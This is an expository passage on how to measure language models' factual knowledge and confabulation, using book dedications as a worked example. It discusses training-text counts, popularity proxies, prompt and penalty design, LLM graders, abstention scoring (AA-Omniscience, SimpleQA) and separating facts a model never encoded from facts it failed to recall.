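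Drawing facts at random from a catalog produces many questions that every model gets right or every model gets wrong. These questions don't help rank models, but they do help estimate how often models make things up, which a set chosen for its difficulty cannot do. The catalog also has gaps, and the result applies only to the facts it lists.

### Counting a fact in training text

For the few models whose training text is public, a researcher can search that text directly for the fact. Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026), in *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, built a searchable index of all 7.4 trillion tokens used to train OLMo 3. The work took seven days on 16 machines with 380 processor cores each and used about 100 terabytes of storage.

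An exact search suits a dedication with unusual wording, because every copy uses the same words. It misses pages that give the same fact in different words, such as a blog post explaining that the author wrote the book for a late brother. If the dedication is a common one like "For my parents", the search also returns matches from many other books. If ten websites copy one page, the count rises by ten, but developers may have removed nine of the copies before training.

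Names are also hard to search for. The word "Buffalo" can mean a city in New York, an animal or a football team, and a passage about the city may call it "the Queen City" or "his hometown" instead. In *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) labeled every mention of a person, place or thing in English Wikipedia, including indirect ones like these. They then compared searching by label with ordinary text searches for 1,000 subjects. Against each text search, the label search found more relevant passages for at least 66% of subjects.

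Adding aliases to a text search made its results less accurate. As the researchers looked at more results for each subject, the share that were about the subject fell to 27% for a search that used every known alias and ignored capitalization. It fell only to 84% for a search that used the standard name alone, and stayed above 97% for the label search.

Kandpal and colleagues counted the documents that name both the subject and the answer, which catches many paraphrases. Gottesman and colleagues trained small models on the labeled text and tested them on PopQA. The number of passages naming both tracked accuracy better than page views or counts of either name alone. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, a 2025 study of an open model, also found a correlation of 0.93 between the logarithm of a fact's frequency and the probability that the model recalls it. That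 correlation describes the chance of recall at a given frequency, so individual facts can still fall far from the trend.

Counting shared mentions is riskier for dedications, because an author's biography may name both the novel and the author's spouse without mentioning the dedication. The count would then be highest for dedications to spouses, which are also the easiest to guess, so frequency would seem to explain correct answers that were only guesses. To prevent this, someone has to read the documents and discard those that don't mention the dedication.

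A more basic obstacle is that some models' training text is private. For GPT-3, Kandpal and colleagues scaled up counts from a small open dataset. *When Not to Trust Language Models* calls it an open question whether such counts reflect a private dataset. Kandpal and colleagues found strong agreement between datasets, which is reassuring for common facts, but they discarded every question with a count of zero, and most of the rest had more than 100 documents. Datasets that agree closely on those questions can still differ on rare facts, such as a dedication quoted in only one blog post.

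A fact can also be online but absent from training text because the website's owner doesn't allow AI companies to copy it. Haas and colleagues removed 809 of the 2,664 SimpleQA questions remaining at that stage because their sources had set such restrictions. They note that the answers to niche questions may exist on very few websites, so one publisher's decision can determine whether a fact appears in a model's training text.

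### How well popularity stands in for counts

Some researchers have checked substitutes such as page views against real counts. *The Rise of Parameter Specialization for Knowledge Storage in Large Language Models*, a 2025 paper, compared a popularity score with real counts for 525 concepts in The Pile, a large open dataset, and found a rank correlation of 0.81. (A rank correlation is 1 if two measures put everything in the same order and about 0 if their orders are unrelated.)

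The counts in such a check can be wrong. The video game *Dark Souls* is one of the rarest concepts on that list, with 49 occurrences, which seems far too few for a well-known game. The search may have looked for the title of its Wikipedia page, which includes "(video game)".

Mozafari and colleagues ran the most useful check for obscure subjects. They drew 5,000 subjects from each of five types, such as people and works of art, and counted how often each subject appeared in OLMo's training text. They kept the 200 most mentioned and the 200 least mentioned subjects of each type, then compared their counts with page views and two kinds of popularity judgment from OLMo.

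| Measure | Rank correlation with counts, all subjects | 200 most mentioned | 200 least mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia page views | 0.76 | 0.41 | 0.10 |
| OLMo scores each subject from 0 to 1,000 | 0.75 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| OLMo picks the more popular of two subjects | 0.80 | 0.51 | 0.31 |

The figures are averages over the five types, and those for OLMo come from its 32-billion-parameter version.

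The design explains most of the strong correlations for all subjects. A measure that placed every frequently mentioned subject above every rarely mentioned one, and ordered each group at random, would score 0.75. Page views therefore separate the two extremes well, but the overall figure is little evidence that they do more. The 0.10 may slightly understate how well page views track mentions, because subjects with very few mentions differ little from one another. Still, someone who sorts little-known authors by page views shouldn't expect the order to match how often a model read about them.

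When a model's training text is private, the probabilities the model gives to names can be used instead to estimate how familiar they are. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) measured the average probability that 22 models gave to each token of a name. The rank correlation with page views ranged from 0.51 to 0.85 and averaged 0.70. But an unknown person with a common name would also score highly, and the measure requires access to the model's probabilities. It also risks circularity, because it uses one part of a model's behavior to explain another.

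Another substitute is the number of facts in a database that point to a subject. *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026) compares this count with page views and with mentions in 200,000 Wikipedia articles, and warns against treating the three as interchangeable.

For scholarly work, citation counts have an advantage over page views because nearly every citation repeats the title and the first author's name. In *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, an extended analysis of the 100 references from GPT-4.1, Niimi (2025) found that accuracy began to rise at around 90 citations, and that journal names, volumes and page numbers needed far more citations than titles and first authors did.

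Citation counts are a reasonable stand-in for how often text repeats a dissertation's title, but they are nearly useless for estimating how often it repeats the names in the acknowledgments, which citations leave out. The counts also keep growing after a model's training ends. Niimi collected them in October 2025 for a model whose training text stops in June 2024, so the newest papers' counts include many citations missing from that text.

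All these substitutes describe the subject or the work as a whole, so a test of dedications needs a separate search for each one.

### Do trivial details belong in a benchmark?

AA-Omniscience excludes publishing details and page numbers as part of a broader rule that answers must not depend on knowing a particular source. Jackson and colleagues make an exception for fields such as law, where people need to know the section of an act. Part of the rule is uncontroversial. For example, one draft question asked which error appears in "the example of super.prop", which nobody could answer without the right programming manual open. A revised version named the programming language and the operation that causes the error.

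The rest of the rule reflects the benchmark's aim of measuring knowledge useful at work. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) also leaves out facts that few people need. Its closed-book questions cover topics that many users ask about, and Wikipedia must support every answer, to make it likely that the facts were in the models' training data. Most dedications would meet neither condition.

The line between useful and useless facts is hard to draw, though. The examples in AA-Omniscience's grading instructions include a question about which county contained a 79-acre farm in an Arkansas court case from 1963, and another about which version of a programming library first accepted an empty list in a particular setting. Both facts are about as obscure as a dedication, and the main difference is that somebody might need them at work.

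Dedications and page numbers are hard to infer and easy to check, and developers have little reason to train a model on them deliberately. A good score is therefore more likely to reflect what the model learned from ordinary text.

Some of these details may appear nowhere in the training text, which is a more serious objection than triviality. A question about such a detail measures only whether the model abstains, and questions about invented subjects can test that without library research. *HalluLens*, for example, includes questions about a Hong Kong bookstore that doesn't exist. But models seem less likely to decline to answer when a name is familiar, so asking about the dedication of a real novel, when the training text doesn't include it, is a harder test of abstention than asking about an imaginary bookstore. Questions about missing details are worth including as long as their results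 are reported separately from those for questions that some training text could answer.

### Leakage after publication

Publishing a test's answers can spoil it, especially when the facts are obscure. If a dedication appears only in the book itself, one web page listing the answers doubles the number of texts that state it, and people tend to copy test sets to many sites. Any earlier estimate of the fact's frequency is then out of date. The list also presents each fact as a question and answer, a format that greatly improved recall when Allen-Zhu and Li mixed it into training.

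Jackson and colleagues published only 600 of their 6,000 questions, chosen so that models score about the same on them as on the full set. A later model that does much better on the public questions than on the private ones has probably trained on the public ones.

Bang and colleagues instead write new questions for every run. Over three runs, models' results varied by about one percentage point on average, and the models stayed in the same order. The same approach should work for dedications, because a large library holds far more books than a test needs. A researcher can publish the catalog, the method of drawing books from it and the results, while keeping the list of chosen books private. Even then, testing a model over the internet gives its developer the questions, though not the answers.

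### A sample of 200 dedications

A test of 200 dedications could separate the popularity of the author from the frequency of the fact. The researcher draws books at random from the catalog of one large library and opens each one. A book is eligible if its first edition has a dedication that names someone, and if its title, author and year identify it beyond doubt. "For my parents" doesn't qualify, because it gives no names. The researcher photographs the page and writes down the name, and a second person does the same from the photograph without seeing the researcher's answer.

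The next step is to sort the authors by popularity, using Wikipedia page views from before the models' training text ends. Page views are better for separating extremes than for ranking authors of similar popularity, so the researcher could keep only authors with more than 5,000 views a month and those with fewer than 100 or no article. Authors are easier to sort this way than books because many books have no article of their own.

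The researcher then searches the web and an open training dataset for each dedication, reads the results, and counts the independent pages that state who the book is dedicated to. Copies of the same text count once, and pages newer than the models' training text don't count. A dedication is "quoted" if at least three pages state it and "unquoted" if none do. The researcher again leaves out books with one or two such pages. An unquoted dedication may still be in the training text, because the developer may have trained on the book itself.

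The table uses invented figures to illustrate what such a test might find.

| Author and dedication | Share of eligible books | Books in sample | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little-known author, unquoted | 80% | 60 | 20% |
| Well-known author, unquoted | 15% | 60 | 70% |
| Well-known author, quoted | 4% | 60 | 30% |
| Little-known author, quoted | 1% | 20 | 20% |

With these results, the gap between 20% and 70% would suggest that a familiar author makes a model more likely to confabulate when hardly any text states the dedication. The gap between 70% and 30% would suggest that models make fewer errors about well-known authors when more pages state the dedication. A test that sorted books only by the author's popularity would mix the two effects.

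Spouses could distort both comparisons, because models know more about the families of famous authors. The researcher should record each dedicatee's relationship to the author and either keep the share of spouses equal across the groups or report the results for spouses separately.

The average error rate over the 200 books is 38%, but the groups are not in proportion to the library. Weighting each group by its share of eligible books gives 28%, which is the better estimate for the whole library.

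In this example, finding 20 little-known authors with quoted dedications requires about 2,000 eligible books. Starting from web pages that quote dedications would be quicker, but those pages probably favor dedications that are funny or have a story behind them, and a model may remember these better for reasons other than how often they appeared in its training data.

With 200 books, only large differences can be detected. For a group of 60 books, the margin of error on the error rate is up to 13 percentage points either way, and for the difference between two such groups it is up to 18. The gaps in the table would be easy to detect, but a gap of 10 points could easily be due to chance. For the group of 20, the margin is up to 22 points, so its error rate is only a rough estimate.

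## Asking the questions and scoring the answers

Two researchers could test the same model on the same 200 dedications and publish very different results. One leaves web search on, asks for a best guess and counts only the correct answers. The other turns search off, allows "I don't know" as an answer, and deducts points for wrong answers.

### Running the test

Search makes the largest difference to scores. In *Why RAGs Hallucinate*, do Rosario, Younes and Pires (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-5.4 each of the 1,000 SimpleQA Verified questions three times. From memory, it answered 28.6% correctly and got just over 55% wrong. When it could search a set of documents, it answered 94.8% correctly and got about 2% wrong. The researchers had collected one document for each question, so an ordinary web search would probably help less. Many chat products search automatically, so closed-book testing usually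 requires using a model through its developer interface with search turned off.

The wording of the prompt matters almost as much, as the full figures from Kalai and colleagues' comparison of GPT-5-mini and o4-mini show. The models first got the SimpleQA questions alone, then the same questions with a note saying that only correct answers earn credit and that they should guess if unsure.

| Model and prompt | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
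|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, question only | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| GPT-5-mini, asked to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini, question only | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| o4-mini, asked to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

The note made GPT-5-mini answer an extra 62% of the questions, but its accuracy rose by less than 6 percentage points. Only about one in eleven of the extra answers was correct, so the model had mostly been right to abstain. The note changed almost nothing for o4-mini because it was already guessing. Using both prompts takes twice as many queries, but it separates what a model can recall from how willing it is to answer.

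Jackson and colleagues chose a prompt between these two for AA-Omniscience. They ask for the answer without an explanation and add that admitting ignorance is better than being wrong. They don't specify how much better, so the prompt doesn't establish whether a model should answer at 50% confidence or only at 90%. Kalai and colleagues would state the penalty in the prompt. They concede that leaving it out is closer to ordinary use, since people rarely tell a chatbot how confident it needs to be. Either choice is defensible if every model gets the same wording and the researcher publishes it.

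Asking each question several times reduces the effect of luck. Do Rosario and colleagues found that 1% to 3% of results on individual questions changed from one run to the next. Jackson and colleagues ran their whole benchmark ten times on a sample of models, and the scores hardly changed, so they normally run it once. A test of 200 questions is small enough to be worth running five times.

The researcher should average the runs rather than give credit for a fact if any of the responses is right. *KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a method for training models to abstain, treats a question as within a model's reach if at least one of several responses is correct. This makes sense in training, where the aim is to find answers worth reinforcing, but in a test it rewards guessing, because a model with a 10% chance of guessing a dedicatee has a 57% chance of being right at least once in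 eight independent tries.

### Grading the responses

Graders need rules for unclear responses before the test starts. If a book is dedicated to "Anna Reed", the author's wife, the rules should establish whether "Anna" and "his wife" count as correct, partly correct or wrong. Jackson and colleagues' grading instructions include a question about who first proposed the "fake barns" thought experiment in philosophy. One response was that the model did not know, but that it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet. The grader must count this as an abstention, although Ginet is the right answer. If 20 of a model's 200 responses were wrong guesses hedged in this way, the rule would lower its wrong-answer rate by 10 percentage points.

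Most benchmarks use a language model to grade answers. Jackson and colleagues chose Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash because it agreed with human graders more closely than three other models, including GPT-5. Do Rosario and colleagues used a panel of three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and all three agreed on 98.9% of responses.

The remaining disagreements followed a pattern. In one of the three runs, a daily usage limit left 815 responses with a vote missing. When the researchers added the missing votes, 12 grades changed, 10 of them in favor of a product from CustomGPT.ai, the company all three researchers work for. That is a reason for caution, though they published every vote so others can check the result. Agreement among the three models also doesn't show that people would agree with them, since all three could share a mistake.

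With only 200 dedications, a person can grade every response in an afternoon. For a larger test, someone should check a random sample of each grade, including abstentions. Do Rosario and colleagues found a fault during their trial runs that would have scored every abstention as a wrong answer, badly lowering the score of any cautious model.

### What a wrong answer should cost

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer costs $L$ points. If a model's answer has probability $q$ of being right, answering earns on average

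$$q - L(1-q).$$

This is more than zero only if $q > L/(1+L)$. If $t$ is the confidence above which the model should answer, then $t = L/(1+L)$, and solving for the penalty gives

$$L = \frac{t}{1-t}.$$

For example, a threshold of 80% requires a penalty of $0.8/0.2 = 4$ points. Ten answers that each have an 80% chance of being right will average eight correct and two wrong, for a total of $8 - 2 \times 4 = 0$. The average total would be 5 points if each answer had a 90% chance of being right, and −5 at 70%.

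Do Rosario and colleagues used this penalty. GPT-5.4, working from memory, averaged −1.93 points per question, so it would have scored much higher by never answering.

The 2025 paper by Kalai and colleagues wrongly pairs a 75% threshold with a penalty of 2. Under the formula, a penalty of 2 gives a threshold of 67%, and a 75% threshold requires a penalty of 3, the value given in their 2026 paper.

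Giving credit for abstaining has the same effect as penalizing errors. With a penalty of 3, a correct answer scores 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −3. Adding 3 to each score and dividing by 4 gives 1, 0.75 and 0, which leaves the ranking of models unchanged. Kalai and colleagues used this version in their prompts because they thought the incentive was easier to understand.

The mathematics of penalizing wrong answers is old, and some exams, such as India's engineering entrance exam, have long deducted points for them. But no formula can set the size of the penalty, which depends on how much the error would harm the person who relies on the answer. A made-up dedicatee does little harm if a reader is only curious, but much more if a publisher is about to print the name.

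Telling a model about the penalty for errors can change its score. Kalai and colleagues deducted one point for each error on SimpleQA. GPT-5 averaged 0.05 points per question when the prompt mentioned no penalty, and 0.18 when it included an equivalent rule. Grok 4 improved from 0.02 to 0.22, Claude Opus 4.5 from 0.07 to 0.14, and Gemini 3 Pro from 0.43 to 0.46.

### Three scores from the same answers

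AA-Omniscience deducts one point for a wrong answer, which makes the threshold 50%. If $c$ is the number of correct answers, $p$ the number partly correct, $i$ the number incorrect and $a$ the number of abstentions, its main score is

$$\text{index} = 100 \cdot \frac{c-i}{c+p+i+a}.$$

The index runs from −100 to 100, and is zero when a model gives as many wrong answers as correct ones. Jackson and colleagues also report accuracy, which is $c$ divided by the total, and a hallucination rate:

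$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{p+i+a}.$$

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all of a model's responses that aren't fully correct.

The table applies these formulas to invented results for four models on 200 dedications, with no partly correct answers. The margins are 95% confidence intervals.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Accuracy | Index | Hallucination rate |
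|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 120 | 20 | 30% ± 6 | −30 ± 12 | 86% ± 6 |
| B | 50 | 20 | 130 | 25% ± 6 | +15 ± 8 | 13% ± 5 |
| C | 140 | 50 | 10 | 70% ± 6 | +45 ± 12 | 83% ± 9 |
| D | 20 | 60 | 120 | 10% ± 4 | −20 ± 8 | 33% ± 7 |

Model A has higher accuracy than Model B because it gives 10 more right answers, but it also gives 100 more wrong ones. Model B scores higher if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than a tenth of a point, so almost anyone who cares about errors should prefer it. In this case, the hallucination rate and the index both rank Model B higher.

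They rank Models C and D differently. Model D's hallucination rate is less than half of Model C's, although D gives more wrong answers and far fewer right ones. Model C answered most of the questions correctly, so its rate is based on only the 60 dedications it didn't get right, 50 of which it answered wrongly.

Learning more can even raise the rate. If Model B learned 100 of the 130 dedications on which it abstained, and nothing else changed, it would have 150 right, 20 wrong and 30 abstentions. Its hallucination rate would rise from 13% to 40% with no additional errors. The rate is useful for studying whether a model notices what it doesn't know, but the share of all questions answered wrongly, not this rate, shows how often a user will get a false answer.

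The confidence intervals depend on the number of questions. For accuracy, the margin is $1.96\sqrt{r(1-r)/n}$, where $r$ is the share of right answers and $n$ the number of questions. For the index, with $w$ as the share of wrong answers, it is

$$196\sqrt{\frac{r+w-(r-w)^2}{n}}.$$

The margin for the hallucination rate uses the same formula as the margin for accuracy, but $n$ counts only the questions the model didn't get right, which is why Model C's margin is the widest in that column. These formulas assume a simple random sample of books, and weighting the groups usually widens the margins. Running the test five times on 200 books still samples only 200 books, so the repeated responses can't count as extra questions.

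The 45-point gap between Models A and B on the index is far too large to be chance, but the 5-point gap in accuracy might be chance, depending on which books each model got right. Suppose both models got the same 40 books right, A alone got another 20, and B alone got another 10. The margin of error on the difference would then be 5.3 points, so chance could just about explain the gap. If A instead got all 50 of B's books right plus 10 more, the margin would be only 3 points and the difference would be clear. Anyone comparing two models should therefore compare them question by question.

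### AA-Omniscience's results

AA-Omniscience applies these scores to 42 topics in business, health, law, software, the humanities, and science and engineering. An automated system running on GPT-5 wrote the original 6,000 questions from authoritative sources and revised or removed the ambiguous ones. It also tested models from many developers to make sure the questions were hard enough. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that the wording could favor GPT-5 and related models. The questions are all in English, and many of the sources come from English-speaking countries.

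In November 2025, only three of the 36 models scored above zero on the index. Artificial Analysis (2025), the company that runs the benchmark, announced that all the others were more likely to hallucinate than to answer a difficult question correctly. The word "difficult" matters because the questions had been filtered to keep them hard.

Grok 4 and GPT-5 had the highest accuracy, 39%. Their hallucination rates were 64% and 81% respectively, so Grok 4 got about 39% of all the questions wrong and GPT-5 about 49%. Claude Opus 4.1 had the best index, 4.8, with an accuracy of 36%. With 6,000 questions, the margin of error on that index is about 2 points, so it was above zero by more than chance would explain. No model led in every field.

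Scores on the original questions then rose quickly. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview ranked first on a later version of Artificial Analysis's results page, with an index of 33.

In October 2026 the company released version 1.1, with 3,000 questions. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the new version leaves out questions that had become too easy and the 600 that were already public, adds new questions and corrects others. It also uses a newer grader, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Scores from the two versions are therefore not directly comparable, and most models score lower on the new one.

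In November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest index, 54, on the results page for Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. Claude Opus 5.5 had 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 had 46, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, and Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, 4%.

The formulas make it possible to work out some of the missing figures, which the table marks as "about".

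| Model | Correct | Wrong | Index | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original version: Claude Opus 4.1 | 36% | about 31% | 4.8 | about 49% |
| Original version: GPT-5 | 39% | about 49% | about −10 | 81% |
| Original version: Claude Haiku 4.5 | 16% | about 22% | about −6 | 26% |
| Version 1.1: Gemini 4 Carbon | about 59% | about 5% | 54 | 11% |
| Version 1.1: Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | about 22% | 46 | about 69% |

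Claude Fable 5.1 is a real example of the problem with Model C. It got only about 22% of the questions wrong, yet its hallucination rate was about 69%. Claude Haiku 4.5 got the same share wrong on the original version, but its hallucination rate was only 26%. Jackson and colleagues class Haiku as relatively reliable, although more than half of the answers it gave were wrong.

Gemini 4 Carbon's lead is easier to defend, because it gave about 17 fewer wrong answers per hundred questions than Claude Fable 5.1 and only about 9 fewer right ones. Gemini 4 Argon's 4% is not a sign of great knowledge. It was not among the top three on the index, so it must have answered fewer than half of the questions correctly.

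### A model that never answers

A model that abstained on every question would score zero on the index. In November 2025 that would have ranked it fourth out of 36, ahead of GPT-5, even though it would be useless. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge this problem but point out that no real model behaved this way. The most cautious one answered 42% of the questions, and the next most cautious answered 65%.

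Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, found the same result on SimpleQA. Ravikumar rescored eight models from 2024 with penalties of 1 and 2 points, and never answering beat all of them at both. The reason follows from the penalty. A model with a share $r$ of right answers and $w$ of wrong ones scores above zero only if $r > Lw$, which is the same as

$$\frac{r}{r+w} > \frac{L}{1+L} = t.$$

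The share of its answers that are right must therefore exceed the threshold. OpenAI's o1-preview, the best of the eight models, was right in 47.0% of the answers it gave, just short of the 50% needed when the penalty is 1.

This ranking is correct for someone who loses as much from a wrong answer as they gain from a right one. They would have been better off not asking o1-preview those questions. But the index doesn't measure knowledge. Model D has learned 20 dedications and a model that never answers has learned none, yet D scores 20 points lower.

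Jackson and colleagues suggest reducing the penalty to half a point in a future version. The silent model would still score zero, but fewer models would fall below it. GPT-5's November 2025 score would rise from about −10 to about +14, and Model A's from −30 to exactly zero. The smaller penalty would also lower the threshold for answering from 50% to 33%, which favors models that guess more. The change would be good if users can tolerate more errors, but not if its only purpose is to move the silent model down the ranking.

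The problem is more serious when developers use the same scoring to train models. Gao and colleagues trained small models with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for an error, and the models often ended up abstaining on every question. Training compared several responses to the same question and reinforced the better ones. On many questions, every response was either wrong or an abstention, so the abstentions scored higher. Once a model abstained every time, its responses all scored the same, and training had no better response to reinforce.

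In the main results on questions that people had typed into Google, training Qwen2.5 with this reward raised its abstention rate from 32.5% to 83.0%. Its correct answers fell by almost half, from 23.0% to 11.9%. Because its wrong answers fell even more, from 44.5% to about 5%, its index would have risen from about −22 to +7, and a developer who looked only at the index would have seen a clear improvement.

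Gao and colleagues report a different score that gives a silent model zero out of 100:

$$\text{reliability} = (1-a)(1-w) + a\,r,$$

where $a$ is the share of abstentions. Model B scores 48 and Model A scores 39, so the order is sensible. But a model that answers every question wrongly also scores zero. The formula therefore treats constant confabulation as no worse than silence, which makes it a poor choice for a test of confabulation.

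Artificial Analysis has partly avoided the issue in its Intelligence Index, which combines nine benchmarks. AA-Omniscience contributes up to 15 of the index's 100 points, 10 for accuracy and 5 for a low hallucination rate. A model that answered nothing would earn the full 5 because it never hallucinated. With its November 2025 results, GPT-5 would have earned 4.9 points in total, so even this formula can rank a silent model above an informative one.

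Ravikumar proposes reporting the score at several thresholds, along with the abstention rate. For a small test, it is simpler to publish each model's number of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. Readers can then apply whatever penalty they choose, and they can see if a model abstained on all 200 questions.

### Questions with nothing to find

Some tests include questions that a system should not answer. In one test, Do Rosario and colleagues had intended every document in their collection to contain the answer to its question, but when they checked, 18 did not. They kept those 18 questions as "canaries", since a system that is supposed to answer only from the documents should decline them. A system lost 4 points for each canary it answered, even if the answer was true.

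They put each canary to three commercial systems three times. Google's system answered 53 times out of 54, OpenAI's 12 times and CustomGPT.ai's 9 times. Google's system had the highest ordinary accuracy, at 96.8%, and CustomGPT.ai's had the lowest, at 86.6%. With a penalty of 9 points for each error or answered canary, CustomGPT.ai's system scored higher than Google's. OpenAI's system scored highest at every penalty from 1 to 9.

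Even with only 18 questions, Google's system differed from the other two by too much for it to be luck. The difference between OpenAI's and CustomGPT.ai's systems could easily be chance. The researchers discovered afterwards that the Google and OpenAI systems were instructed to decline when the documents lacked the answer, but CustomGPT.ai's was not. CustomGPT.ai's system still declined most often, so the missing instruction probably didn't help it.

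These canaries do not suit a test of memory. Google's system gave the right answer in 33 of its 53 responses, presumably because the model had memorized the facts. Answering from memory breaks a rule to use only the documents, but in a closed-book test the right answers would be evidence of knowledge.

Books without a dedication would work better. A researcher could add 40 of them to the 200 and ask whom each is dedicated to, using the same wording as for the other books. "It has no dedication" would be correct, "I don't know" would be an abstention, and any name would be a confabulation, however plausible. These results should stay separate too, because a model that always abstains would make no errors on these books. Someone has to look through each book first, since publishers sometimes put a dedication on the copyright page or at the back.

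## Telling a missing fact from one the model cannot recall

A model that names the wrong dedicatee may never have learned the right one, or it may have learned the name but failed to recall it. Either way, the answer is marked wrong. The difference matters because more training text or a larger model may fix the first problem, while the second calls for better ways of drawing on what the model already knows.

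Calderon and colleagues illustrate the second problem with the band Oasis. A model may be unable to name the famous band that played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, even though it has learned the fact and answers correctly when asked where Oasis played its first gig.

### Asking again in other words

The simplest check is to reword the question. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) did this for TriviaQA and SimpleQA questions that two small open models had answered wrongly. They varied the wording, the instructions and the randomness of the models' output, without adding hints. With about ten wordings per question, the models gave the right answer at least once for 62% of the questions. They were wrong every time on 36% and expressed uncertainty on the other 2%.

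Kim and colleagues use "confabulation" only for the 36%. They treat that figure as an upper limit on the share of facts the models could not reach, because an eleventh wording might still work.

A single right answer doesn't prove that a model remembers the fact either, because repeated tries give it more chances to guess correctly. On a typical question that they sometimes got right, the models answered only 13% to 17% of the 30 wordings correctly, so the 62% probably includes some lucky guesses.

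One version of the test invited the models to say "I don't know" if uncertain. The share of questions they got wrong every time then fell from 36% to 4%, and the share on which they admitted uncertainty at least once rose to 32%. These figures exaggerate how cautious the models became, since one admission was enough to move a question from the first group to the second.

### Completing the original passage

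Calderon and colleagues instead test for memory by giving a model the passage in which the fact probably appeared during training and checking whether it can supply the missing value. Their benchmark, *WikiProfile*, contains 2,150 facts from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles, with ten questions about each fact. One article describes how three former members of the band Friends Again formed Love and Money with the bassist Bobby Paterson.

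Two of the ten questions test whether the model has encoded this fact. In the first, the model gets the article's text up to the word "bassist" and has to continue. The second gives the same text but ends by asking for the bassist's name. Four closed-book questions test recall without the passage. Two are direct questions, which ask for the bassist, and two are reverse questions, which name the bassist and ask for the band. The last four are multiple-choice versions of those four.

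Each model responded to every question eight times. If $c$ responses were correct and $i$ were incorrect, it passed when

$$\frac{c}{c+i} > 0.5.$$

The formula ignores abstentions and partly correct answers, which made up less than 5% of responses. In a test of dedications, abstentions might be much more common, and a model that abstained seven times and guessed correctly once would pass. Such a test should count abstentions as failures to recall.

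A model has encoded a fact if it passes either of the two passage questions, and it knows the fact if it passes all four closed-book questions. The researchers switched off thinking (the reasoning a model writes before its answer) for the passage questions so that the model couldn't work out a value it hadn't stored. They ran the closed-book questions with and without thinking, which gives five profiles. The table shows the share of facts with each profile for eight of the 13 models.

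| Model | Not encoded or known | Encoded, not recalled | Encoded, recalled only with thinking | Encoded, recalled directly | Not encoded, known with thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.6% | 10.9% | 14.9% | 72.2% | 0.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.5% | 18.1% | 13.0% | 66.4% | 0.1% |
| GPT-5 | 4.0% | 12.2% | 21.5% | 61.6% | 0.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 6.8% | 17.6% | 17.9% | 56.6% | 1.0% |
| GPT-5 mini | 14.0% | 19.0% | 20.3% | 43.5% | 3.2% |
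| Gemma 3 27B | 23.1% | 31.6% | 8.6% | 36.2% | 0.5% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 56.7% | 28.9% | 3.6% | 10.4% | 0.4% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 85.2% | 13.0% | 0.5% | 0.9% | 0.5% |

Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5, two leading models of 2025, had encoded 98% and 95% of the facts. Without thinking, they failed to recall 26% and 34% of all the facts despite having encoded them. Missing facts were the main problem only for the smallest models.

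Calderon and colleagues compared rare facts, taken from the least-viewed fifth of pages, with popular facts from the most-viewed fifth. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 94.5% of the rare facts and 99.5% of the popular ones, but it directly recalled only 63.3% of the rare facts it had encoded, against 84.6% of the popular ones. So it had encoded and could directly recall about 60% of all the rare facts and 84% of the popular ones, a gap of 24 points. If it had encoded both groups equally well, the gap would have shrunk by only 3 or 4 points.

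### A harder test for recall than for encoding

Part of the gap between encoding and recall comes from the definitions. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of passing any question about a fact, with or without the passage, and each result is independent. It would pass at least one of two questions 99% of the time but all four questions only 66% of the time, so it would seem to have a serious recall problem even though the passage made no difference. Real results are not independent, since a model that passes one wording of a question usually passes the other, but the definitions still make encoding easier to show than recall.

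GPT-5 recalled about 65% of its encoded facts when it had to pass all four questions, but 82.9% when only the direct questions counted. About half of the shortfall is therefore due to the reverse questions. Someone who wants to know whom a novel is dedicated to doesn't need the model to work backwards from the dedicatee, so 17% is a better estimate of the failure rate for that use than 35%.

Reverse questions are hard because models trained on "A is B" often fail to learn "B is A", as Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) found in *The Reversal Curse*. *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024) describes their training data as sentences about invented celebrities. A model trained on the sentence naming Daphne Barrington as the director of *A Journey Through Time* may be unable to answer who directed the film.

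*An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) attributes part of the problem to training models to predict each word from the ones before it, which gives them practice in only one direction. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, point out that the problem persists even with trillions of words of training text, because most facts are rare and may never appear in the other order. They propose training on each text backwards as well as forwards, while keeping names intact.

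Calderon and colleagues found that the difficulty disappeared in multiple-choice questions, where reverse questions were about as easy as direct ones for four models and easier for the other nine. They conclude that models hold the association in both directions but can't always recall it. The options may also have let the models work forwards, for example by recalling the bassist of "Love and Money" when that band is one of the choices and matching him to the question. Both explanations imply that the fact is not missing from the model.

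### Could the passage give the answer away?

If the model can guess a fact from the passage, the completion test doesn't show that the fact is encoded. The passages average 116 words, far more than a question contains, and the extra words may narrow down the answer.

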